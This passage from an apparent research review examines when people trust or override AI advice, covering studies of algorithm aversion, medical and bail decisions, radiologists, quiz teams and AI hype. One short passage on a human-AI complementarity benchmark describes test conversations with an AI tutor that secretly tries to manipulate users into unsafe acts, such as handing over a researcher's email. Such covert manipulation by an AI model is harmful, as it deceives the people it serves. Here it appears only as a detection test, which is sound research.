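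A panel of coders, not the participants, rated capability and personal treatment for 93 kinds of decision. The analysis therefore shows that participants favoured AI for the kinds of decision where the coders thought it capable. Researchers need experiments to find out whether changing someone's belief changes what they do.

### Estimates and forecasts

People readily leave counting to a machine. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and estimated again. The researchers told them that the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the advice was always correct.

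People gave advice 0.11 more weight on easy photographs, and about 0.14 more on hard ones, when they thought it came from the algorithm rather than the crowd. Someone who first guessed 200 people and saw advice of 300 would therefore move their estimate 11 to 14 people further towards 300 if the advice was labelled as the algorithm's. People also gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, so difficulty mattered about as much as the label. In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, and the algorithm's advice got clearly more weight only on hard photographs.

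*Adapting to the algorithm* describes a similar pattern. Participants received feedback on their own performance and knew the accuracy of an algorithm that gave recommendations. Most asked for its help with the harder items and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. That makes sense for anyone who does better than the algorithm on easy items.

Bogert and colleagues' third experiment tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than the correct advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. This gap changed with difficulty, but they do not say in which direction. If the coefficient for this change is coded like the others, the gap almost disappeared on hard photographs, which would mean that people relied on the algorithm most where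 they were least able to notice that it was wrong.

### Matters of taste

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argues that people trust algorithms with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, and distrust them with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. Castelo and colleagues summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the ad for the human and 1.6% on the ad for the algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

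Money and romance differ in many ways besides objectivity, and people who click on advice may not follow it. Another of their experiments is more informative because all participants had the same task, which was to predict the value of a stock index, and could rely on an algorithm to do it. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 among participants who read that share prices depend on numerical indicators and 0.22 among those who read that share prices depend on feelings and intuition.

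The difference nearly vanished among participants who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Their reliance averaged 0.36 when they thought the task was subjective and 0.40 when they thought it was objective. People seem to avoid algorithms for subjective tasks largely because they think algorithms are bad at them. Castelo and colleagues also report in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that a Facebook advertisement for algorithmic dating advice got more clicks when it described quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner.

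Across the wider literature, however, the nature of the task predicts people's preferences poorly. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning each kind of decision involved, and these ratings did not predict when people would favour AI. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. Its full results, posted as *Descriptive Statistics*, put this preference at 0.19 for objective tasks and 0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 69 of the 440 results concerned subjective tasks, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

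### Medicine and hiring

Medical decisions involve measurable facts, but patients also care about being treated as individuals. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were reluctant to use healthcare provided by AI. The paper attributes much of this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will apply a standard procedure and miss what is particular about the patient.

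In three of their experiments, participants compared two providers of skin-cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. The first provider was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. Participants saw how well each had performed and gave their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. They tended to prefer the human to a computer that performed equally well. When the computer performed better, the average ratings were:

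| | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4. Pezzo and Beckstead therefore objected, in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020), to the original paper's statement that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better. They calculated that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was a human or a computer. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had meant that people count being an AI against a provider, as they would a higher price, and that enough accuracy can make up for it. They said they had never claimed that people always reject AI.

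The two sides largely agree that participants chose a better computer over a worse human, but less enthusiastically than they chose a better human over a worse one. Pezzo and Beckstead emphasize the first finding, which matters more for predicting what patients will choose when one provider really is better.

Longoni and colleagues also had people choose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was a human or a robot affected choices most, followed closely by accuracy and then, much further behind, by price. That ranking partly reflects the options offered, because accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. Opinions differed widely, with people placing an average value of −30 on a robot on the study's scale and a standard deviation of 52. If those values were roughly normally distributed, about 28% of participants preferred the robot when accuracy and price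 were equal.

In hiring, people's preference for AI or human judgment may depend on whether they are recruiting or applying. MIT Sloan's article suggests that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal task that AI does better, while applicants see their applications as very personal. A 2026 paper by Liu, Häubl and Castelo reports that people with weaker applications are less receptive to evaluation by algorithm. These applicants may doubt the algorithm's competence, but they may also fear an accurate verdict or hope that a human will make an exception.

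### Personal and moral choices

Many moral questions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't say whether overriding the AI corrected a mistake, but they can observe whether people want its help. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

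Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, compared with 31% and 29% for the others. Someone asking for advice may want to hear a good case for the alternative.

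Park and colleagues then asked people which of three advisers, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as answering an apology, giving to charity or screening job candidates. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them in the same six situations. They refused all three in 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message to a friend, though those choices involved different situations.

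People refused to let an AI act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions affecting other people (40%). People with the strongest values refused help with drafting far more often than those with the weakest (41% compared with 16%). All these choices were hypothetical. No human adviser was available, so the study does not show whether people would rather have asked a friend.

### Judging advice and acting on it

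Many experiments ask people to rate advice that won't affect them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that compares these raters with people who must decide whether to accept a recommendation. The decision-makers generally preferred human advice, whereas the raters showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as those from humans, but were more likely to adopt the plans from humans. The preference for humans was weaker when a decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

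Favourable ratings of an AI's advice may therefore overstate how many people will act on it. Qin and colleagues' results support this, because the preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. *Not all AI is created equal* offers less support. It found a preference for humans of 0.14 standard deviations where researchers measured behaviour and 0.23 where they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. People's opinions of AI, whether favourable or unfavourable, may be more extreme than their behaviour, which would fit both of these meta-analyses but not the one on bystanders.

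Even the behavioural results may predict overrides poorly. Most of this research compares an AI with another person, often an expert, but someone deciding whether to override an AI usually compares it with their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that people chose an algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgement. Someone who would rather see a doctor than use an AI may still accept the AI's answer if no doctor is available. Behavioural evidence is also limited, as only 67 of the 440 results in *Not all AI is created equal* measured behaviour, and only 21 came from field settings.

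The results also vary with the study design and the type of AI. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when different participants judged the AI and the human than when the same participants judged both. They also found a stronger preference for physical robots than for algorithms. *Not all AI is created equal* found the reverse, and robots received the worst responses of all (0.83 against them, from only 13 results).

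The preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and the preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear being replaced are slower to embrace AI. Countries differ in too many other ways for the data to show whether this is right.

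### Doubts about competence or a wish for a human?

Someone who rejects an AI's advice may think it is probably wrong, or may simply not want to take advice from a machine. Antoniou separates the two with a model in which a person approves an answer if

expected quality, given the evidence and the source ≥ dislike of the source

Expected quality is a compromise between what the person already believed about the source and how good the answer looks. Suppose someone thinks economists' answers deserve 7 out of 10 on average and chatbots' answers 5, and then sees an answer that looks like an 8. If they weight the prior belief and the evidence equally, they will expect a quality of 7.5 from the economist and 6.5 from the chatbot. If the evidence is clear enough to get 90% of the weight, the figures are 7.9 and 7.7. Good evidence almost eliminates the difference due to beliefs, but it doesn't reduce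 a plain dislike of chatbots.

Much of people's reluctance to defer to AI appears to be about competence. *Not all AI is created equal* found that people favoured humans by 0.53 standard deviations when the AI performed worse than the human, 0.23 when it performed equally well and 0.11 when it performed better, though the last figure is not clearly different from zero. People also showed no preference for non-expert humans over AI. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable. This preference disappeared in a second study, where advisers differed in accuracy and participants could see how accurate each one was.

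People still prefer humans when AI performs equally well, perhaps because they want a human or because they believe average accuracy is a poor guide to their own case. Uniqueness neglect is partly a belief of this latter kind. A patient can accept that a system is right 90% of the time and still expect it to be wrong about them because their body is unusual. Longoni and colleagues found no reluctance when the AI tailored its care to the patient, which fits this explanation. Reluctance also disappeared when a human oversaw the AI's decisions, but people may have valued the human as a check on errors or simply wanted one involved.

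Whether a decision involves emotions seems to make little difference. Qin and colleagues repeated their analysis, replacing ratings of the need for personal treatment with ratings of how much each decision involved emotions. When coders thought the AI was not more capable than humans, people favoured humans by about 0.5 standard deviations, whether or not the decision was emotional. When coders thought the AI was more capable, people had no clear preference for either kind of decision.

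A wish to keep control is harder to explain as doubt about competence. Park and colleagues asked participants whom they would consult and whom they would let act, with the same advisers and six situations each time. The advisers' judgement was presumably just as good in both cases, yet refusals tripled when participants decided whom to let act. *Not all AI is created equal* similarly found that people favoured humans by 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy, but by only 0.05 when its autonomy was limited.

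The differences between fields also fit poorly on a simple scale from numbers to feelings. The results in the table come from *Not all AI is created equal*.

| Field | Preference for humans (standard deviations) | Chance that the AI response is more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 0.12 | 47% |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 0.18 | 45% |
| Healthcare | 0.19 | 45% |
| Investing and finance | 0.26 | 43% |
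| Social welfare | 0.40 | 39% |
| Law and public safety | 0.45 | 38% |
| Transport | 0.80 | 29% |

Finance is full of numbers but did no better than entertainment or healthcare. Setting aside transport, which had just seven results, only social welfare and law and public safety did clearly worse than operations and management. In those fields, an AI may decide what happens to someone who has little say, which may trouble people more than whether the task is subjective.

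### Findings from before the chatbots

AI has changed quickly, and much of this evidence is old. The experiments on dating advice, medical AI and crowd counting came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The newest article in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis is from 2022, and the newest in *Not all AI is created equal* is from 2023. Castelo and colleagues found that the belief that machines can't handle language or emotion was very important, but that belief is harder to hold after a long conversation with a chatbot.

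In *Not all AI is created equal*, the preference for humans over AI fell from 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people judged the AI's competence and performance about as favourably as a human's (a difference of 0.02 in the AI's favour). But they still felt less favourably towards it, by 0.17, and their behavioural responses were less favourable by 0.19. This suggests that perceived competence is not all that matters.

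Experiments with chatbots have found less reluctance to rely on AI in the kinds of decision where older work would predict it. Participants in Antoniou's experiment showed no bias towards human answers on both objective and subjective economic questions. Park and colleagues' participants were willing to consult an AI about personal and moral matters in 88% of choices. People may now trust AI too much in medicine. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people overtrusted medical advice from AI even when its accuracy was low, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*.

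## Do people overrate their own judgement when they override?

Overriding an AI well requires comparing its accuracy with your own, so people who know exactly how accurate the AI is can still go wrong by misjudging themselves. Suppose a user knows that an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions. The user is right on 60% but believes the figure is 80%. If their mistakes are independent of the AI's, they will disagree with it on 45 questions in every 100 and be right on only 15 of those. Because they overrate themselves, they expect to be right in 57% of disagreements, so they override every time. They get 60 questions right, when they could have got 75 by always accepting the AI's answer.

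### People who overestimate their score

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, looked for this mistake in an experiment with 249 people. They suspected that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did, makes people rely on AI too little.

He et al. gave participants multiple-choice logic questions about short passages. In one passage, a physician argues that a country must have few ulcers because its doctors prescribe little ulcer medicine, and participants had to pick the fact that would most strengthen the argument. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The questions came in two batches of six, and the researchers arranged for the AI to be right on four in each. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers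 sorted them into three groups by comparing the first estimate with the actual score.

| First batch | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Finished right after starting wrong, when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
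| Finished right after starting right, when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer least often, and would have done much better by accepting all of its answers, 67% of which were right. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. But overconfidence alone doesn't explain the last row of the table. Someone who is merely overconfident should be good at keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong, and these people rarely did. They also seem to have been poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The row is noisy, though, because each person saw only two wrong answers from the AI in a batch.

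A bigger problem is that under-reliance can itself produce overestimation, because the researchers measured overestimation against the final score, which already depends on how people used the AI. Suppose two people each start with two right answers and believe they finished with four. One accepts the AI's corrections, finishes with four and counts as accurate. The other rejects the corrections, finishes with two and counts as an overestimator, even though both rated themselves equally.

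Luck can also produce this pattern. In the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, 73% overestimated their score, compared with 11% in the highest-scoring quarter. A similar gap would appear if everyone guessed that they got about four questions right. A cleaner test would be to ask people, before they see the AI's advice, how many questions they got right, and compare that estimate with the score from their first answers.

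Between the two batches, about half the participants took a tutorial of four questions. It showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong choices they had made were wrong. The AI gave misleading advice on two of the four. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

The effect on their decisions is less clear. Those who had overestimated themselves became more likely to accept the AI's correct advice when their first answer was wrong (from 24% to 36%) and to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (from 29% to 52%). Neither change met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues set because they were running several tests. Among people who had underestimated themselves, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 55%.

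He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made this second group overconfident or discouraged them from relying on the AI by revealing its mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people with unusually good or bad first scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, with or without a tutorial. Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and it shows no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second batch.

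### Professionals who discount advice

Expertise may make people less willing to listen to advice, even though it should help them decide when to override it. In Experiment 4 of *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Everyone answered four questions, saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and answered again. Two questions were close to the professionals' field: whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The others were about Tesla's car deliveries and the weight of a person in a photograph.

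The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any of the advice, less than people typically do in such experiments.

Logg and colleagues scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For example, the advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. Tesla fell short, so the advice scored 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The public and the professionals were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from people, but the public did better when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals had largely ignored the advice with the algorithm label.

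This striking result depends on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was terrible. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they happened (a Brier score of 1.55), so ignoring it was right in that case. The experiment also didn't show how good the professionals thought they were. They may have given the advice little weight because they overrated themselves, or because they were used to distrusting unexplained numbers from strangers in their work.

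### Judges and radiologists

Overrides in real work are harder to score, because the decision often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If a bail judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by studying courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Defendants whom a strict judge detains resemble some whom a lenient judge releases, so the lenient judge's cases help to show what the strict judge's defendants would have done if released. The researchers then compared pretrial misconduct under each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of people.

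"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These percentages count judges rather than overrides, so a judge in the 90% may still have made many good overrides. But if most judges override no better than chance, they are evidently poor at telling which cases they should override.

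According to the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists who read images with an AI's help fell well short of an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. The comparison measures how well doctors combine the two sources of evidence, not how many of them beat the AI.

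The first mistake leads to too many overrides. The second, subtler mistake is to treat the AI's evidence as separate from one's own when the two overlap. Suppose a disease is present in half of all cases, and a radiologist and an AI each look at a scan and put the probability at 70%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, and the probability would rise to 84%. But if both relied only on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds nothing and the probability is still 70%. A radiologist who overlooks this becomes too confident whenever the AI agrees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds the same point into a general model, where the benefit of AI advice depends partly on what it adds to the information a person already has.

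Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance.

### Knowing something the machine doesn't

Experts can reasonably reply that they see things the algorithm can't. A doctor may have spoken to the patient, and a shop manager may know that the road outside is about to close. An algorithm that is more accurate on average can still be worse in those cases. The bail study partly supports this reply. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the successful 10% of judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges tended to overreact to dramatic events, so extra information doesn't help if it is the wrong thing to act on.

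People also waste valuable information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Consider a manager whose algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager has a hunch that the first will sell 140, but there is nothing behind it and it sells 100. The manager also predicts 140 for the second, this time because a local school has just ordered 40 extra, which isn't in the algorithm's data. It sells 140. Here is what happens if the manager gives the algorithm the same weight for both:

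| Weight on the algorithm | Final forecast for each product | Error on the first | Error on the second | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 130 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Changing how much the manager trusts the algorithm only moves the error from one product to the other. To remove the error, the manager has to accept the first product's forecast unchanged and completely override the second.

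In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, so they stuck too closely to them when they had useful information of their own and strayed too far from them when they had none. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

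The bias can be partly corrected. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which kinds of information the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25%. That makes sense, because the manager can't tell that the algorithm's data leaves out the school's order without knowing what the data includes. In a third experiment, they steered people away from averaging and towards using private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

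*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes changing the question, by asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use rather than asking for their own forecast. The manager would answer "nothing" for the first product and "add 40" for the second, and the baseless hunch would not enter the calculation. The paper includes a proof, for simplified models of human error, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions.

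Experts with a bad record of overriding may still know something useful. Their record may be bad because they apply that knowledge to every case, including the many where it isn't relevant.

### How often do overrides of recent models help?

Ordinary people now know better than the AI on fairly few questions, at least in the set that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The set covers difficult science, reading comprehension, fact-finding, puzzles and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from a few people recruited online.

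The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. By subtraction, the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%. If the people had insisted on their own answer every time, they would have lost about three right answers for each mistake they corrected. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to approximate this by choosing between the answers based on the AI's and the people's confidence, and reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

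In a few cases, people did about as well as AI. One set of conversations involved an AI tutor that might secretly be trying to get the user to do something unsafe. People were slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini at judging whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious (83.3% compared with 81.7%). They noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model was better at detecting suspicious links. This looks like another case of people having useful knowledge that the machine lacks, though the set contained only 60 test conversations.

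Xu and colleagues also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for 122 questions on which the model was least confident. Participants rejected its suggestions 23% of the time when the model was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to how the used-car shoppers behaved. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

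These were laypeople answering questions that were often far outside their knowledge. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were good at the task. In a quiz tournament, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old by 2026. On the questions that teams answered together, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

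The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who picked the correct AI whenever either was right would have scored 77.6%, so the players must have answered some questions correctly when both AIs were wrong.

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. It is tempting to read these as shares of all decisions, but they have different denominators:

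- Under-reliance is the share of cases in which the team kept its first answer, out of those where that answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an AI's response. There were 998 such cases, so 3.9% is about 39 missed chances.
- Over-reliance is the share of cases in which the team changed its answer, out of those where it started right and at least one AI was wrong. With 666 cases, 1.7% is about 11 mistakes.

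The counts may be unreliable, because no decision should fall into both groups, yet the two add up to 1,664 and the paper reports only 1,440 decisions. The under-reliance figure also makes teams look better than they were, because it leaves out those that gave up a wrong answer and then followed the wrong AI. When players didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI to trust, they succeeded 83.3% of the time.

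Still, these teams used AI much better than the participants in most of the experiments so far. One likely reason is that a right answer in a quiz is often easy to recognise once someone else says it. Another is that the players usually knew when they didn't know. In the 998 cases where their first answer was wrong and help was available, they were unsure of it 820 times, and they kept only 1.1% of those answers. When they were confident in a wrong answer, they kept it 16.9% of the time. Most of the missed chances therefore came from misplaced confidence.

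Agreement from an AI made this worse. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one, and the teams kept their answer in 64.5% of them. The players may have been making the radiologists' second mistake, treating a teammate's agreement as fresh evidence when both had been misled by the same clue. The players did better when they were right and neither AI agreed with them, giving up their answer in only 12.9% of 62 cases.

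Gor and colleagues found that teams with middling quiz skills struck the best balance in how much they relied on AI. Some strong teams relied on it too little, and some weak teams relied on it too much.

In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf, and a wrong answer could cost points. The players could override an AI in advance by muting it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have scored with the AIs left on. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. When deciding whether to mute an AI, the players could judge it on a run of answers they had just heard it get right or wrong, which is easier than judging a single answer before learning whether it is correct.

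### Why a better AI makes the average override costlier

As an AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more right answers for them to spoil. If people go on overriding in the same way, a growing share of their overrides will be detrimental. The used-car shoppers rejected about 39% of wrong verdicts and 28% of right ones. With those rates held fixed, the results of 100 yes-or-no decisions would change like this:

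| AI's accuracy | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 75% | 31 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| 90% | 29 | 4 | 25 | 21 |
| 99% | 28 | 0.4 | 28 | 27 |

The number of overrides hardly changes as the AI becomes more accurate, but the shoppers would lose far more right answers by overriding. They would lose about one for every 30 overrides with the 60% accurate AI, and one for almost every override with the 99% accurate AI.

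In practice, people may notice the improvement and override less often, which would reduce the total damage. But they may also find the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Xu and colleagues observe that many of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong were hard for people too, so the 39% in the example could fall as the AI improves. The table also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are.

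As AI systems improve, even people who judge their own skill correctly have to keep revising how it compares with the system's. Information that the system doesn't have remains useful however good the algorithm becomes. The manager who knows about the school's order should still add 40 to the forecast until somebody enters the order into the system's data.

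## Does hype change how people use an AI's answers?

People often form an opinion of an AI's competence before they use it, from advertisements, benchmark scores or a colleague's recommendation. Any of these can make the system sound better than it is. Researchers can measure the effect of hype by giving people the same system with different descriptions, then comparing what they think of it and how they use its answers.

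Hype is unlikely to help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because a claim about overall quality doesn't show which answers are right. It may still make people override the AI less, which can help or hurt depending on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an advertisement persuaded the used-car shoppers to reject 10% of the AI's right verdicts instead of 28%. If their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones stayed the same (a d-prime of 0.3), they would reject about 16% of its wrong verdicts instead of 39%. With the 75% accurate AI in that experiment, their share of right decisions would rise from 64% to 72%. With an AI no better than a coin toss, it would fall from 56% to 53%. Even a false advertisement can therefore improve decisions if people were overriding a good system too often.

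### One model under several descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people in the US one of six language models to work with. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Participants first saw a landing page with a model's name, its release year and scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity.

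The page showed a third of participants a description of the model they were about to use (the "matched" group). Another third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family ("oversold"), and the rest saw a description of a weaker one ("undersold"). Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

With the model's help, everyone then tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters. One of the better answers for B, L, M, P and F was "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films". The best entry in each task won $10.

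| | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence before use (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Expected usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Whether the model met expectations, phrase task (1 to 3) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| Similarity of phrases to the model's own wording (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Before use, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence 0.67 points higher than the undersold group did. Most of that gap came from underselling. The undersold group's ratings were 0.54 points below the matched group's, while the oversold group's were only 0.13 points above, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is stronger evidence that modest descriptions lower expectations than that hype raises them.

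The paper lists the first questionnaire before the landing page in its procedure, but its analysis assumes the opposite order. The listed order is probably a mistake. If people had answered first, the page could not have caused the initial gap in perceived intelligence, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

The gap between the groups narrowed as people used the models but did not close, even though the oversold group had worse models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so two-thirds of oversold participants used a weak model and two-thirds of undersold participants used a strong one. If people had rated only what they experienced, the undersold group should have ended up giving higher ratings.

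People submitted better work when the model they actually used was stronger, but the model's description made no detectable difference. GPT-5 scored the submissions, and its scores correlated only weakly with human raters' scores (about 0.3, much the same as between the human raters). The study could therefore have missed a small effect of the description.

Participants thought better of the model if it had met their expectations or if they had come to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. The quality of their work had little to do with how their opinions changed. A company that oversells a model may therefore disappoint its users even when the model does the job well.

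### Copying the model's words

The phrase task came closest to measuring overriding, because people could use the model's suggestions unchanged or write something different. Morabito and colleagues compared each submission with the most similar message the model had sent. They scored similarity by how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other, with identical texts scoring 1. Oversold participants scored 0.32 and undersold participants 0.17, which suggests that people who expected more of the model changed its wording less.

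Oversold participants also sent more and shorter messages than undersold participants, and their messages were more often bare commands like "Try again". Undersold participants more often built on the model's ideas.

But this comparison doesn't account for which model people actually used, and people with a weak model may have had more reason to keep asking for something else. Still, the weak models can't easily explain the whole pattern of copying. The matched group's mix of models was exactly the average of the other two groups' mixes. If only the real model mattered, the matched group should have scored about 0.25, halfway between the other two, but it scored 0.15. It should also have scored about 0.25 if overselling raised copying as much as underselling lowered it. The figures fit better if overselling makes people copy more while underselling makes little difference.

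The similarity scores may also be misleading, because the usual formula depends on the length of the AI's reply. Someone who copied "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" (28 characters) exactly would score 0.1 if the full reply had 280 characters and 0.5 if it had 56. If the oversold group's models wrote shorter replies, its similarity scores would be higher even if everyone copied equally often.

The effect did not appear in the job applications, where every group's submissions stayed very close to the model's draft. The phrase task was the most open-ended of the three and always came last, so the experiment cannot show whether the kind of task or the time spent with the model made the difference.

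None of the tasks asked people to catch a wrong answer. People who kept the model's joke were adhering to its output, but no one can say whether rewriting the joke would have made it better or worse. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions of an AI change people's beliefs about it and perhaps how much they adhere to its output, but it did not test whether people can tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

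Morabito and colleagues argue that hype would matter more in experiments where people choose whether to accept an AI's advice. That choice determines whether the final answer is right, so a change in trust should change accuracy. In their own tasks, the model produced most of the work regardless of what people thought of it. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that people who think more highly of an AI also follow its advice more.

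### When there is no AI at all

Some companies advertise AI that plays little part in the product, a practice known as "AI washing". Several computer mice, for example, are sold as "AI-assisted" although the AI doesn't help with pointing or clicking. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested the effect of such claims by having 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse that was described in three ways.

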